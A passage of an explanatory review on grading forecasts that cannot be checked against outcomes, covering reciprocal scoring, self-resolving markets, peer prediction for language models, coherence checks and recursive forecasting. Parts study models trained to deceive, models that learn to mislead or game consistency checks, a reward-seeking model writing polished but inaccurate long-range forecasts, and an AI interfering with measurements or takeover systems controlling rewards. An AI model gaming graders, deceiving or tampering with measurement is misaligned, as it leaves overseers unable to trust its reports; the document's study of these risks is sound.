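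The reciprocal group did worse than the Brier group on the second measure (p = 0.03), but that measure has a flaw: it rewards narrow ranges. Participants gave five percentiles for each quantity, from the 5th to the 95th, and the measure adds up the squared distance of each from the outcome. Suppose someone's percentiles for the temperature are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees, and it turns out to be 75. Their total is 1,125. Someone who enters 80 five times gets 125, despite claiming to be certain of a wrong answer. The Brier group's typical ranges were narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two.

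A more important limitation is that the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes. The experiment shows that ordinary people work harder and forecast better when they have to predict the forecasts of a panel with that incentive. A question that never resolves has no outcome on which to base the panel's prizes.

### Thirteen pandemic policies

Karger and colleagues then tried reciprocal scoring on questions that couldn't resolve. In the summer of 2020, they recruited two teams of a dozen forecasters with strong records, and the teams did not communicate with each other. The forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, first with no change in policy and then under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. They also forecast 2021 deaths for some of these scenarios. Each person's bonus depended on the squared distance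 between their forecasts and the other team's medians.

The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In their combined forecasts, they favored a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they expected to prevent more than 40,000 deaths in 2020. They expected the least from a $20 billion vaccine prize.

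Nobody can observe what those policies would have done, but later research on similar ones gives a partial check. It found that contact tracing and bans on large gatherings had relatively little effect, as the forecasters had predicted. It found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than many that American authorities issued.

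The forecasts for no change in policy are easier to check. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual number was just under 379,000. The error of about 99,000 is more than twice the largest effect the forecasters expected from any policy. For 2021, they predicted about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. These errors weaken the argument that the teams' agreement shows the forecasts were sound, because both teams could read the same epidemiological models and news and could easily make the same mistake. The policy ranking could still be right, since an underestimate of the whole epidemic could leave the order unchanged.

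### Low effort, private information and collusion

Reciprocal scoring can also reward people for agreeing on an answer none of them has worked on. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and who win a prize only if all three give the same number. Each could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modeling. If the other two are going to say zero, the third can win only by saying zero too.

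Karger and colleagues' remedy is to include at least one forecaster who everyone knows will do the careful work. The others then have to do it too for their answers to match. This assumes that everyone who does the work reaches the same number. Careful people often disagree on a question like whether a research plan rests on a sound idea, and the obvious answer may be the best guess at what the others will say. Karger and colleagues also suggest recruiting people who care about their reputations, requiring them to contribute to team discussions, and having outsiders rate their written reasons.

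For private information, they recommend large teams whose members share what they find. Suppose one forecaster has read a relevant article in an uncommon language, and each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it. The chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the forecaster can safely use it. This works for obscure public information but doesn't help the expert with the unpublished pilot study, which nobody else can find.

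Two friends on opposite teams could also agree on a number and skip the work. The suggested protections are to keep team membership secret, monitor people's reasoning, and use more than two teams or compare each forecaster with randomly chosen members of another team. These make it harder for people to coordinate, but two copies of an AI model will tend to give similar answers without coordinating, so each will score well against the other whether or not the answers are right.

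Nineteen participants in the pandemic study completed an anonymous survey, and 12 of them said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, with an average difference of about 15%.

### Markets that resolve themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a reference forecaster who has seen everyone else's forecasts. For the replication question, their market would work like this:

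1. The market opens at a starting probability, such as 50%.
2. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and reports a new probability.
3. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows whether they are the last.
4. The last report becomes the reference, r.
5. The last k forecasters get a flat fee. Everyone before them gets a payment for improving on the previous forecast, measured against r.

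If p is a forecaster's report and p₀ is the one before it, then

payment = r ln(p/p₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

This score is a reward, so higher is better. It equals the improvement in the log score (also called cross-entropy) on a question that resolves fractionally at r. Suppose a model moves the market from 50% to 30%. If the last forecaster reports r = 25%, the model gains 0.125. If the last forecaster reports r = 45%, it loses 0.045. A forecaster who repeats the previous number scores zero, so if a group agrees on an arbitrary answer, everyone after the first forecaster scores zero.

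The flat fee exists because forecasters can influence the people who come after them. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which a market stands at 50% and the next forecaster has private evidence that could lead to a belief of either 49% or 99%, but in fact leads to 49%. If the forecaster reports 99% instead, and the last person has almost no evidence and believes it, the last report will also be about 99%. Under the payment formula, the forecaster earns about 0.64 by lying and would earn almost nothing by telling the truth.

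Putting more people between a forecaster and the reference reduces this influence, because their evidence pulls the market back. Srinivasan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the influence that remains. If each later forecaster has a separate clue that is right 70% of the time, their formula guarantees that 45 forecasters bring the influence below one percentage point. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the guarantee requires 149. Fewer might be enough in practice, but either number is a large panel for one question about one study.

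With enough forecasters in between, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters:

- are rational, care only about their expected payment, and know this about one another;
- start from the same prior beliefs about the question and everyone's evidence;
- reveal their evidence through their forecasts, because different evidence always leads to a different probability;
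- have evidence that is independent once the true answer is fixed;
- all have evidence that is at least somewhat informative but never overwhelming.

The independence assumption is the hardest to meet. If 45 forecasters have all read the same misleading review article, they have far fewer than 45 independent pieces of evidence, and the last forecaster will probably repeat the article's mistake. Even when all the assumptions hold, some bad equilibria remain, such as one where everyone swaps the meanings of "yes" and "no". Srinivasan and colleagues consider this implausible, and say the most important next step is to test the market with real people.

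Earlier designs for self-resolving markets had mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes two play-money experiments. In one, participants predicted the share of black balls, and self-resolving markets were as accurate as ordinary ones, though the review suggests that participants may not have understood the difference. In the other, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary market and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions, although participants may have had no useful information about those questions.

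*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design in which traders can submit evidence as well as forecasts, and the evidence, rather than a forecast, decides the result. If the question is which of two AI models is better at some task, the evidence is test questions with answers. Once the market has collected a set number of these, it picks a winner at random, with odds that favor the model that got more of them right.

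The randomness limits how much traders can gain by withholding inconvenient evidence, but it makes the result less informative. Suppose one model gets 70% of the test questions right and the other gets 50%. The better model might win 98% of the time if a setting called the temperature is 0.05, but only 55% of the time if it is 1. Someone also has to check the evidence. Hossain and colleagues warn that the guarantees of peer prediction, in which people are paid according to one another's reports, don't carry over directly when the traders do the checking. They propose an AI judge whose decisions traders can dispute by staking money. The result then depends on the judge and on which evidence people chose to submit.

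### Peer prediction for language models

The methods so far need probabilities, but people usually want written answers from AI models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score written answers by how well they help to predict other models' answers. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, the predictor, estimates the probability of one model's answer with and without seeing the answer being graded. The score is the difference:

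score = log P(other answer, given the graded answer) − log P(other answer).

The grader adds up the changes in log-probability that an answer causes in the other models' answers, and a higher total is better. In one example, a model answered a question about legal evidence with nonsense about a mind-reading expert. Seeing that answer lowered the log-probability of another model's answer from −309.0 to −325.4, so the nonsense scored −16.4.

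The idea is that an informed answer helps predict both the correct answers of other models and their likely mistakes. If the predictor knows how the models' answers are related, the average score equals the mutual information between them, a measure of how much one answer reveals about another. A model can't raise this average by distorting its answer. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are therefore an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium has a higher average score. Some have the same score, however. For example, if every model swapped "yes" and "no", the answers would predict one another just as well.

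The proof assumes that all the models share the same prior beliefs. A second proof covers models with different prior beliefs, and its result holds approximately when there are many answering models and many predictors, all drawn from the same population.

They tested the method on 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, from mathematics to law. The questions had known answers, which they hid from the method and used only to check it. In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model, which was originally 50.8% accurate, to give deceptive answers and then tried to undo the damage. To do this, they collected answers from four copies of the original model, one of which was told to deceive, and trained the damaged model to prefer the answers with high peer prediction scores. The predictor had only 135 million parameters.

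| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Best accuracy after peer prediction training | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.9% | 62% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

Training on an AI judge's ratings worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The result is impressive for such a small predictor, although three of the four answering models were honest.

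Peer prediction also did well at telling honest models from deceptive ones, even when the models were more than 100 times the size of the predictor, and it generally worked better as the size gap grew. The judge's ratings were worse than guessing when the models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak predictor can't solve the problem itself, so it relies more on the answer it is shown, and a misleading answer harms its predictions more. They found the same pattern with a model that Wen and colleagues had trained on human approval, which had learned to mislead people without being told to.

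The method is much less reliable on single questions. Across many combinations of model and predictor, the honest version of a model scored higher than the deceptive version of the same model on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the combination. A grader would therefore need to average over many questions.

The correlation between average score and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. So the method worked best in subjects where people can often check the answers anyway.

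The usefulness of the scores also depends on the predictor. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a predictor of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion, so wrong answers tended to score higher with the larger predictor. Qiu and colleagues explain that correlations with a right-or-wrong label are always low, but that doesn't account for a negative one. They recommend trying several predictors on questions with known answers and keeping the best. A grader who does this is assuming that the same predictor will also be the best on questions that nobody can check.

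### When models share a mistake

Because peer prediction compares models with one another, it could fail when most of them are wrong in the same way. Qiu and colleagues tested this by changing how many of four models were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored better. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, the honest models still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

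Honest models can cause the same problem if they have learned the same falsehood. Suppose four honest models answer many yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". Three of the models learned from one flawed source, so they always agree with one another and are right 60% of the time. The fourth is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Under an ideal predictor, the average scores would be:

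| Model | Accuracy | Information about the other three models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three that share a source | 60% | 1.40 |
| The fourth model | 90% | 0.04 |

The least accurate models get by far the highest scores. This is consistent with the proof, which shows only that a model can't gain by distorting what it believes. But if the fourth model also knows what the flawed source says and can only answer "yes" or "no", it could raise its score to 2.08 by repeating the source.

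Qiu and colleagues checked that the method doesn't simply reward similar models. It still worked with models from three different developers, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. These results are more reassuring about deception than about shared misconceptions, because different developers train their models on much of the same public text. A shared misconception might even explain the negative correlation in general knowledge, although Qiu and colleagues didn't test this.

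### Experts who agreed on the wrong exponent

Human experts can also share a mistake for a long time. The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how quickly the work of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers grows with n. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps, so its exponent is 3. Over several decades, researchers lowered this to about 2.37. The exponent can't be lower than 2, since the answer alone contains n² numbers, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. In October 2026, OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, which outside researchers have since re-proved. On 24 November, the company released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026).

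Suppose that a year earlier, a grader had asked two models whether the exponent was 2, and had scored them against a panel of experts whose average forecast was 80%. (This figure is invented, but it fits what many of them expected.)

| Model's forecast that the exponent is 2 | Loss against the panel | Loss against the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.01 |

The grader would have chosen the wrong model. The usual protections would not have helped, because the experts were neither lazy nor colluding. A second panel would probably have agreed with the first, since all the experts had seen the same evidence. The best known exponent kept falling, and nobody had proved that it had to stop above 2. A self-resolving market would have had the same problem, because its later forecasters would have brought little independent evidence.

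This single example was chosen because the consensus was wrong. It doesn't show that the experts' confidence was unreasonable, since an 80% forecast should fail one time in five. In the Good Judgment data, the forecaster closer to the crowd was usually the better one, but the crowd there was more accurate than most of the people being scored against it. When an AI model's forecasts draw on knowledge the panel lacks, this kind of score treats the resulting differences from the panel as error.

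A grader can find out how far to trust a panel by repeating Witkowski and colleagues' test on recent questions that have resolved. The grader should also keep a list of the unresolved questions on which a model and the panel disagree most. If there is money for a few replications or independent checks, the grader should spend it on those questions and on a random sample of the rest, which can catch mistakes that the model and the panel share.

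## Scoring a model against its own other forecasts

A panel costs money and may share the model's mistakes. Without a panel, a grader can ask the model many related questions and check whether the answers are consistent, or ask the same question again later and score the earlier forecast against the newer one. A model can do well on both tests and still be wrong, so their value depends on how strongly consistency correlates with accuracy.

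### Answers that contradict each other

If a model gives the finding a 30% chance of replicating, it should give it a 70% chance of failing to replicate. If it gives 80% when asked separately, at least one of the two forecasts must be wrong, and the grader can detect this three years before the replication. The contradiction also lowers the model's score whatever the laboratory finds.

| Chance of replicating, chance of failing | Total Brier loss if it replicates | Total Brier loss if it fails |
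|---|---|---|
| 30%, 80% | 1.130 | 0.130 |
| 25%, 75% | 1.125 | 0.125 |

Taking five points off each forecast saves 0.005 in both cases. Forecasts are coherent if they could all come from a single probability distribution. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves more generally that for any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set with a lower total loss under every possible outcome. The guarantee applies only to the total loss. If the finding replicates, 25% was a worse forecast than 30%, and the whole gain comes from the other question.

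Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a test for language models from ten rules of this kind. They treated a model's probabilities as betting odds and calculated the profit that a trader could be certain of making against them. For an event with forecast a and its negation with forecast b, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

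This is zero when a and b add up to 1. For the replication pair, 0.3 and 0.8, it is 0.013, just over the 0.01 they counted as a failure. The same error gives a larger value when a forecast is close to 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they give the trader 0.057.

They then compared these profits with Brier scores for eight language models, which they prompted in different ways. A positive correlation in the table means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

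| Rule | Correlation, prediction-platform questions | Correlation, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) = P(A given B)P(B) + P(A given not B)P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rule for conditional probabilities predicted Brier scores very well, and some of the other rules were useless. Picking the best of ten rules after seeing the results makes it look better than it is, but its correlation was high on both sets of questions. Part of the overall correlation exists because stronger models do better at most things. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam, which doesn't test consistency, also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38.

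There is similar evidence for people. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, wrote a questionnaire on the rules of probability and gave it to participants in three forecasting tournaments. Participants who scored higher made more accurate forecasts, and their scores predicted accuracy better than any other personal or demographic measure collected.

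Whether the best models still break these rules depends on how they are asked. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models already handled mutually exclusive and nested outcomes correctly, and FutureSearch finds that leading agents rarely fail such checks outright. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 research an event and its opposite in separate runs, and the sum of the two probabilities was typically about 22 points away from 100%. Each run does its own searches and may find different evidence, which probably explains much of the gap. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against models' forecasts about stock returns. Incoherence grew when the events had more logical connections, and adding irrelevant details to the question could increase it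 tenfold. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on the law of total probability, the fourth rule in the table. The least coherent model was about 4.5 times as incoherent as the most coherent, and answers were more likely to be wrong on items where incoherence persisted. That conflicts with the weak correlations found for this rule in 2024, although the earlier test used different questions and much older models.

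### Forecasts that describe an implausible world

Forecasts can obey every law of probability and still be implausible together. FutureSearch gives the example of an agent that puts the chance of Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine at 8%, and the chance of Russia invading Austria at 7%. These forecasts are logically consistent because Austria is one of those countries and has the lower probability. But they imply that if Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, there is a 7/8 chance, or about 88%, that it invades Austria. A sensible correction would raise the first forecast slightly and cut the second a lot.

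FutureSearch has a language model review an agent's forecasts on BTF-3, the company's benchmark of past questions, for inconsistencies. The reviewer groups related forecasts by theme and changes those that don't fit with the others. It works in date order, so no change draws on a later question. FutureSearch measures inconsistency by how many percentage points the reviewer changes the forecasts, averaged over all the questions.

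Among nine agents, the one built on Claude Opus 5 was the most consistent, at 0.96 points per question, and the most accurate. The one built on Claude Sonnet 5 was the least consistent, at 2.04 points, and the least accurate. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. Consistency scores, which were computed without outcomes, showed statistically significant differences between 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, four more than Brier scores did on the same 1,430 yes-or-no questions.

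However, the correlation is based on only nine agents. A standard approximation puts its 95% interval at roughly 0.4 to 0.97, and even that assumes the agents are independent, when several run the same model with different software. The extra pairs are also weaker evidence than they look, because separating two agents shows only that the measure is precise. The average length of the agents' answers might separate all 36 pairs without showing which agents forecast better.

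A more awkward problem is that the score may partly measure agreement with the reviewer. The reviewer has to use its own knowledge of Austria to judge that 7% is too high, since no formula decides this. If it is a good forecaster, the number of points it moves a forecast partly reflects how far the agent is from the reviewer's own opinion. That would make this another score against a reference forecast, with the same weaknesses. An agent with an unusual but correct view of the world would look inconsistent. The score would also favor agents that reason like the reviewer, much as the simpler validators that Nie and colleagues tested overrated answers from their own developer's models. FutureSearch could test for this by repeating the analysis with reviewers from several developers and checking whether the ranking changes.

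The reviewer also makes clerical mistakes. In eight revisions it reached one number in its reasoning but recorded another, usually just the first digit of the intended number. FutureSearch corrected these by hand. The company sells forecasts that use this step, so an outside replication would be more useful than a larger run by FutureSearch.

### Does repair make forecasts better?

Because the BTF-3 questions have resolved, FutureSearch could also score the repaired forecasts. The repairs lowered Brier loss for all nine agents, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, and four of the improvements were statistically significant. FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* explains that the reviewer leaves most forecasts unchanged because most questions have no related ones. On the forecasts it did change, the average improvement was 0.0048. These improvements are small, but 0.003 is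 about the gap between second and fourth place on the company's leaderboard, and the review costs a few dollars, while the original research costs thousands.

The agents whose forecasts changed most also tended to improve most, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. FutureSearch takes this as a sign that inconsistency is a kind of error that can be corrected, but the correlation would also be expected if the reviewer were a better forecaster than the weaker agents.

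Paleka and colleagues had earlier tried to repair a model's forecasts by replacing them with the consistent set that the trader would have bet on. This made the model more consistent on the rule they had used, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its accuracy.

Yuan and colleagues explain why adjusting the numbers alone can go wrong. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, which is impossible. The nearest consistent pair is 45% and 45%. If the right answers were 50% and 40%, the adjustment improves both forecasts. If they were 40% and 30%, it improves the second forecast but worsens the first, which was exactly right. The total squared error still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, as the 2007 theorem implies it must. The reasoning behind the forecasts might show which one deserves more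 trust, which the numbers alone don't.

They therefore trained a small language model to read the forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions and produce a new forecast for each. They tested it on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, using GPT-5.1's forecasts as the starting point.

| Method | Change in Brier loss |
|---|---|
| Trained reviewer that reads the reasoning | −9.3% |
| Trained reviewer that sees only questions and forecasts | −2.7% |
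| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs on the same question | −6.6% |
| Nearest consistent numbers | −2.8% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% |

The reasoning accounts for most of the gain, which suggests that repair works mainly by letting one question use evidence the model found while researching another. The untrained model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts worse. Averaging ten runs improved accuracy more than making the numbers consistent did. The best method also needed real outcomes, since Yuan and colleagues trained their reviewer partly on the Brier loss for about a year's worth of resolved questions. Using such a reviewer on questions that never resolve would mean assuming that its training carries over to them.

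### Consistent and wrong

A model that answers 50% to everything would pass several of these checks, including the one for a claim and its negation, but its forecasts would be useless. FutureSearch acknowledges this problem and relies on leading agents' individual forecasts being reasonable. A wider set of logical checks would catch this model, because three candidates for one job can't each have a 50% chance of getting it.

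But no set of coherence checks catches every wrong model. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) points out that a predictor whose answers are always coherent passes every such check, even if those answers are unrelated to the truth. One can build such a predictor by inventing a detailed future and giving 100% to everything that happens in it and 0% to everything else.

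Being consistently wrong may take little effort, though FutureSearch argues that it takes some, since every forecast has to be defensible by itself while all of them err in the same direction. Paleka and colleagues, in their later paper on flawed evaluations, describe a forecaster that guesses who will win an election and bases every other answer on that guess. Its answers are then reasonable given the guess and consistent with one another. A sincere false belief has the same effect. Before OpenAI's proof of November 2026 that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, someone who was confident that it was 2 could have given a dozen related forecasts about faster algorithms without contradicting themselves.

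The danger grows if developers reward consistency directly. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better, as their own repaired forecaster did. They suggest choosing the checks at random, or having a second model search for questions where the first gives inconsistent forecasts. Both methods make the checks harder to game, but neither rewards accurate forecasts over inaccurate ones that are equally consistent.

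FutureSearch considers consistency the best available signal for horizons too long to grade, because nothing in the measure favours 30-day questions over 30-year ones. That is true of the calculation, but the correlation between consistency and accuracy comes from questions that resolved within weeks or months. It might be weaker over decades, where it is easy to tell a coherent story that little evidence contradicts. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will allow a first test over a few years.

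### Why a forecast should not drift predictably

Consistency also applies to one question over time. Suppose a model now gives the finding a 30% chance of replicating, and might be given the result of a pilot study next year. It assigns a 40% chance to a good pilot result, which would raise its forecast to 60%, and a 60% chance to a bad one, which would lower it to 10%. The weighted average of these possible future forecasts is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30, the same as its current forecast. If the average were 40%, the current forecast of 30% would be too low and should already be 40%.

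By the law of iterated expectations, a model's forecast today should equal what it expects its forecast for the same question to be tomorrow. The forecast can change a lot, but nobody should be able to predict the direction from what the model already knows.

A grader can turn this into a test that needs no outcome. For a forecaster who follows the law, the squared changes in the forecast add up, on average, to the fall in p(1 − p), the forecaster's uncertainty. If the forecasts are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.70, the squared changes total 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 0.025, and p(1 − p) falls by 0.03, from 0.24 to 0.21. This forecaster looks about right, but a grader would need many sequences to judge. A model that swings between 0.40 and 0.60 every month adds 0.04 to the total each time while its uncertainty stays at 0.24, which shows that it is reacting to noise.

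He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for predictable changes in belief within a single run of reasoning. A second model read each step and estimated how strongly the first model then believed the claim. They regressed the change in belief on the starting belief. The slope should be zero, and a positive slope means that reasoning tends to strengthen the model's initial view. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions, so two forecasts that started 50 points apart would move almost two points further apart with each step. The average was 0.103 on contested questions of value from a Reddit forum. Forecasts were less accurate where the slope was further from zero.

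When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the slopes differed significantly from zero. He and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 and did not systematically study models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. The models also could not look for new evidence between steps, so the experiments show little about how a forecast changes over months of news.

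### Recursive forecasting

The same law suggests a way to score a distant forecast early. In *Recursive forecasting*, a post published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, Arun proposes asking a model to predict its own next forecast. Each forecast is then scored against the one that follows it, except the last, which is scored against the outcome.

The proposal is for a model that cares about reward only if it arrives soon. In the post's example, developers could check the model's forecasts against reality only when they resolved within about a month, so they graded longer forecasts immediately, by how good they looked. Such a model might make excellent one-month forecasts. If asked about an election three months away, it might give a polished answer that is less accurate than it could be, because it has no reason to make the answer accurate.

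For an election on 7 November, the developer would instead ask the model in August to predict its September forecast, in September to predict its October forecast, and in October to predict the winner. If the candidate wins, the scores might be as follows.

| Date | Forecast | Target | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 0.60 | 0.55, the September forecast | 0.0025 |
| 7 September | 0.55 | 0.70, the October forecast | 0.0225 |
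| 7 October | 0.70 | 1, the outcome | 0.09 |

Each forecast gets its score within about a month. The three errors add up to 0.115, while scoring the August forecast directly against the outcome would give a Brier loss of (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. For an honest forecaster, both methods give the same total on average, which is 0.24 for a forecast that starts at 60%.

To see why honesty is the best strategy, start at the end. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the three forecasts, y the outcome, and I₁, I₂ and I₃ what the model knows on each date. The best report under squared error is the expected value of the target, so in October the model should report

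p₃ = E[y | I₃].

In September its target is p₃, so it should report

p₂ = E[p₃ | I₂] = E[E[y | I₃] | I₂] = E[y | I₂].

The last step uses the law of iterated expectations. The same argument for August gives p₁ = E[y | I₁], the honest forecast of the election. A longer chain only repeats this step.

This result is firmer than most results for panels, where a group can settle on an arbitrary number and no member gains by deviating from it. In the chain, the October forecaster gains by deviating because the election result decides the score, and the September and August forecasters know this. Arun notes that if nothing ever resolved, the model could give any forecast as long as its later forecasts agreed.

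The derivation assumes that the later forecaster has all the information the earlier one had. If the August model had access to a document that its October successor can't get, it scores best by leaving the document out of its forecast, like the expert with the unpublished pilot study. The developer can prevent this by giving the successor the same evidence. Passing along the August forecast is riskier, because a successor that anchors on 60% lets the August model influence the forecast it is scored against.

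### Chains and temporal difference learning

Reinforcement learning has used this idea for decades under the name temporal difference learning. A program estimates how well a game will end, makes a move, estimates again, and adjusts the first estimate towards the second. The rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where V(s) is the estimate in the current situation, s′ is the next situation, r is any reward received in between, γ is a discount and α sets the size of the adjustment. In the election chain there is no reward in between and no discount, so r = 0 and γ = 1 until the result arrives. With α = 0.1, the August estimate moves from 0.60 to 0.595, the September estimate from 0.55 to 0.565 and the October estimate from 0.70 to 0.73. The August estimate has moved down although the candidate won. Over many elections the October estimates become accurate first, then the September ones,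 and the August ones last.

Arun means recursive forecasting to give a good forecaster a reason to try, whereas temporal difference learning makes a poor forecaster better. The developer explains the scoring to the model, which might then forecast honestly before any training on the chain.

Similarly, a commenter on the forum post *Higher-order forecasts* suggests splitting a prediction market about 2050 into a chain of one-year markets, each about next year's price. Another replies that an active market already does this, because a trader who expects the price to rise can buy now and sell next week. In a market with little trading, the chain doesn't help, because people have no strong reason to expect next year's price to be accurate. According to a third comment, markets about other markets are also easier to manipulate. An AI developer doesn't have the problem of too few traders, because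 it can ask its model for a forecast on any date.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using a model's later forecast as a training target even for questions too vague to resolve, such as whether ChatGPT had a positive effect on English education. The later forecast contains more information, but according to the paper it may be too noisy if the model is not accurate enough. This method also cannot correct an error that the model makes at both dates, because there is no final outcome to check the forecasts against.

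### How a small bias accumulates

A chain can magnify a bias that would hardly matter in a single forecast. Suppose the model likes giving optimistic answers, as if it received a bonus of 0.04p on top of its score. With m as the expected target, it minimises

(p − m)² − 0.04p,

and setting the slope, 2(p − m) − 0.04, to zero gives p = m + 0.02. Each forecast is two points above its expected target.

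In a chain of three forecasts about the replication, the grader scores each of the first two against the next one. A model whose actual estimate is 30% reports 32% in the last forecast. The expected target for the middle forecast is therefore 32%, and the model reports 34%. In the first forecast it reports 36%, which is 6 percentage points too high. If the grader had scored the first forecast directly against the outcome, it would have been only 2 points too high.

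Shorter intervals between forecasts give earlier scores but more bias. If a model believes the probability is 30%, quarterly forecasts over three years would raise its first report to 54%. With weekly forecasts, 35 are enough to raise it to 100%.

Not every error builds up like this. If the model is bad at forecasting elections, that error affects the last forecast and carries over to the earlier ones without growing. Bias that does accumulate can be detected, because the forecasts fall by two points per step on average, while unbiased forecasts don't drift. If the changes have a standard deviation of ten points, then by the earlier formula about 200 independent steps would reveal the drift. Arun expects training on the chain to remove the bias, since every step penalises it. That seems right for a bias that the score can detect, but the correction has to start at the outcome and work backwards,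 because training pulls the earlier forecasts towards a biased target until the last one is accurate.

A footnote to the post adds that the bias compounds linearly under the Brier score but exponentially under the log score. This is true only of the odds. Under the log score, the same bonus gives

p = m + 0.04p(1 − p),

so the shift in the probability is at most 0.01, at p = 50%, and shrinks towards either end. Each step multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by about 1.04. That is exponential growth, but the probability slows down as it approaches 100%.

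| Forecasts in the chain | First report under the Brier score | First report under the log score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36% | 32.6% |
| 12 | 54% | 41% |
| 35 | 100% | 63% |

All three rows start from a belief of 30%. The comparison depends somewhat on the size of the bonus relative to each score. But even if the grader halves the log score, so that both rules give the same penalty for a small error at 50%, the log score's shift never exceeds the Brier score's 0.02. The difference matters most for rare events. One biased step turns a 1% forecast into 3% under the Brier score and about 1.04% under the log score. The log score is therefore probably the better choice for a developer worried about accumulated bias, though the footnote seems to imply the opposite.

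### What has to hold

The final outcome has to be trustworthy, since every earlier score depends on it. In Arun's example, the question is which method of auditing AI models will prove most effective, and the developer measures effectiveness on models it has deliberately trained to misbehave. The forecaster would then favour a method that works on those models, whether or not it catches real misbehaviour. The problem is worse if the question is whether AI systems will take over, because systems that did so might control the rewards. A forecaster that expected this would report whatever it thought those systems would reward, and the distortion would pass back along the chain of forecasts. The post recommends using the method mainly for events that resolve well before any takeover.

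The model also has to believe the developer will carry out the scoring. If it suspects its answer won't be scored, it goes back to writing answers that look good. Developers can build credibility by keeping their commitments to models. They may not need to score every answer, since a model that expects a score only some of the time might behave almost as well. But for a ten-year question, the model has to believe the chain will continue through ten years of new models and perhaps new management.

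Forecasts must not alter the result, but a published forecast could do so at several points in a chain. Arun also warns against training another AI system to obtain favourable forecasts. That system might learn to interfere with the final measurement, and the forecaster would correctly predict this and give it a favourable forecast.

Even when all of this holds, the method works only on a model that optimizes for a good score. One that optimizes mainly for pleasing its users would still give them the answers they hoped for.

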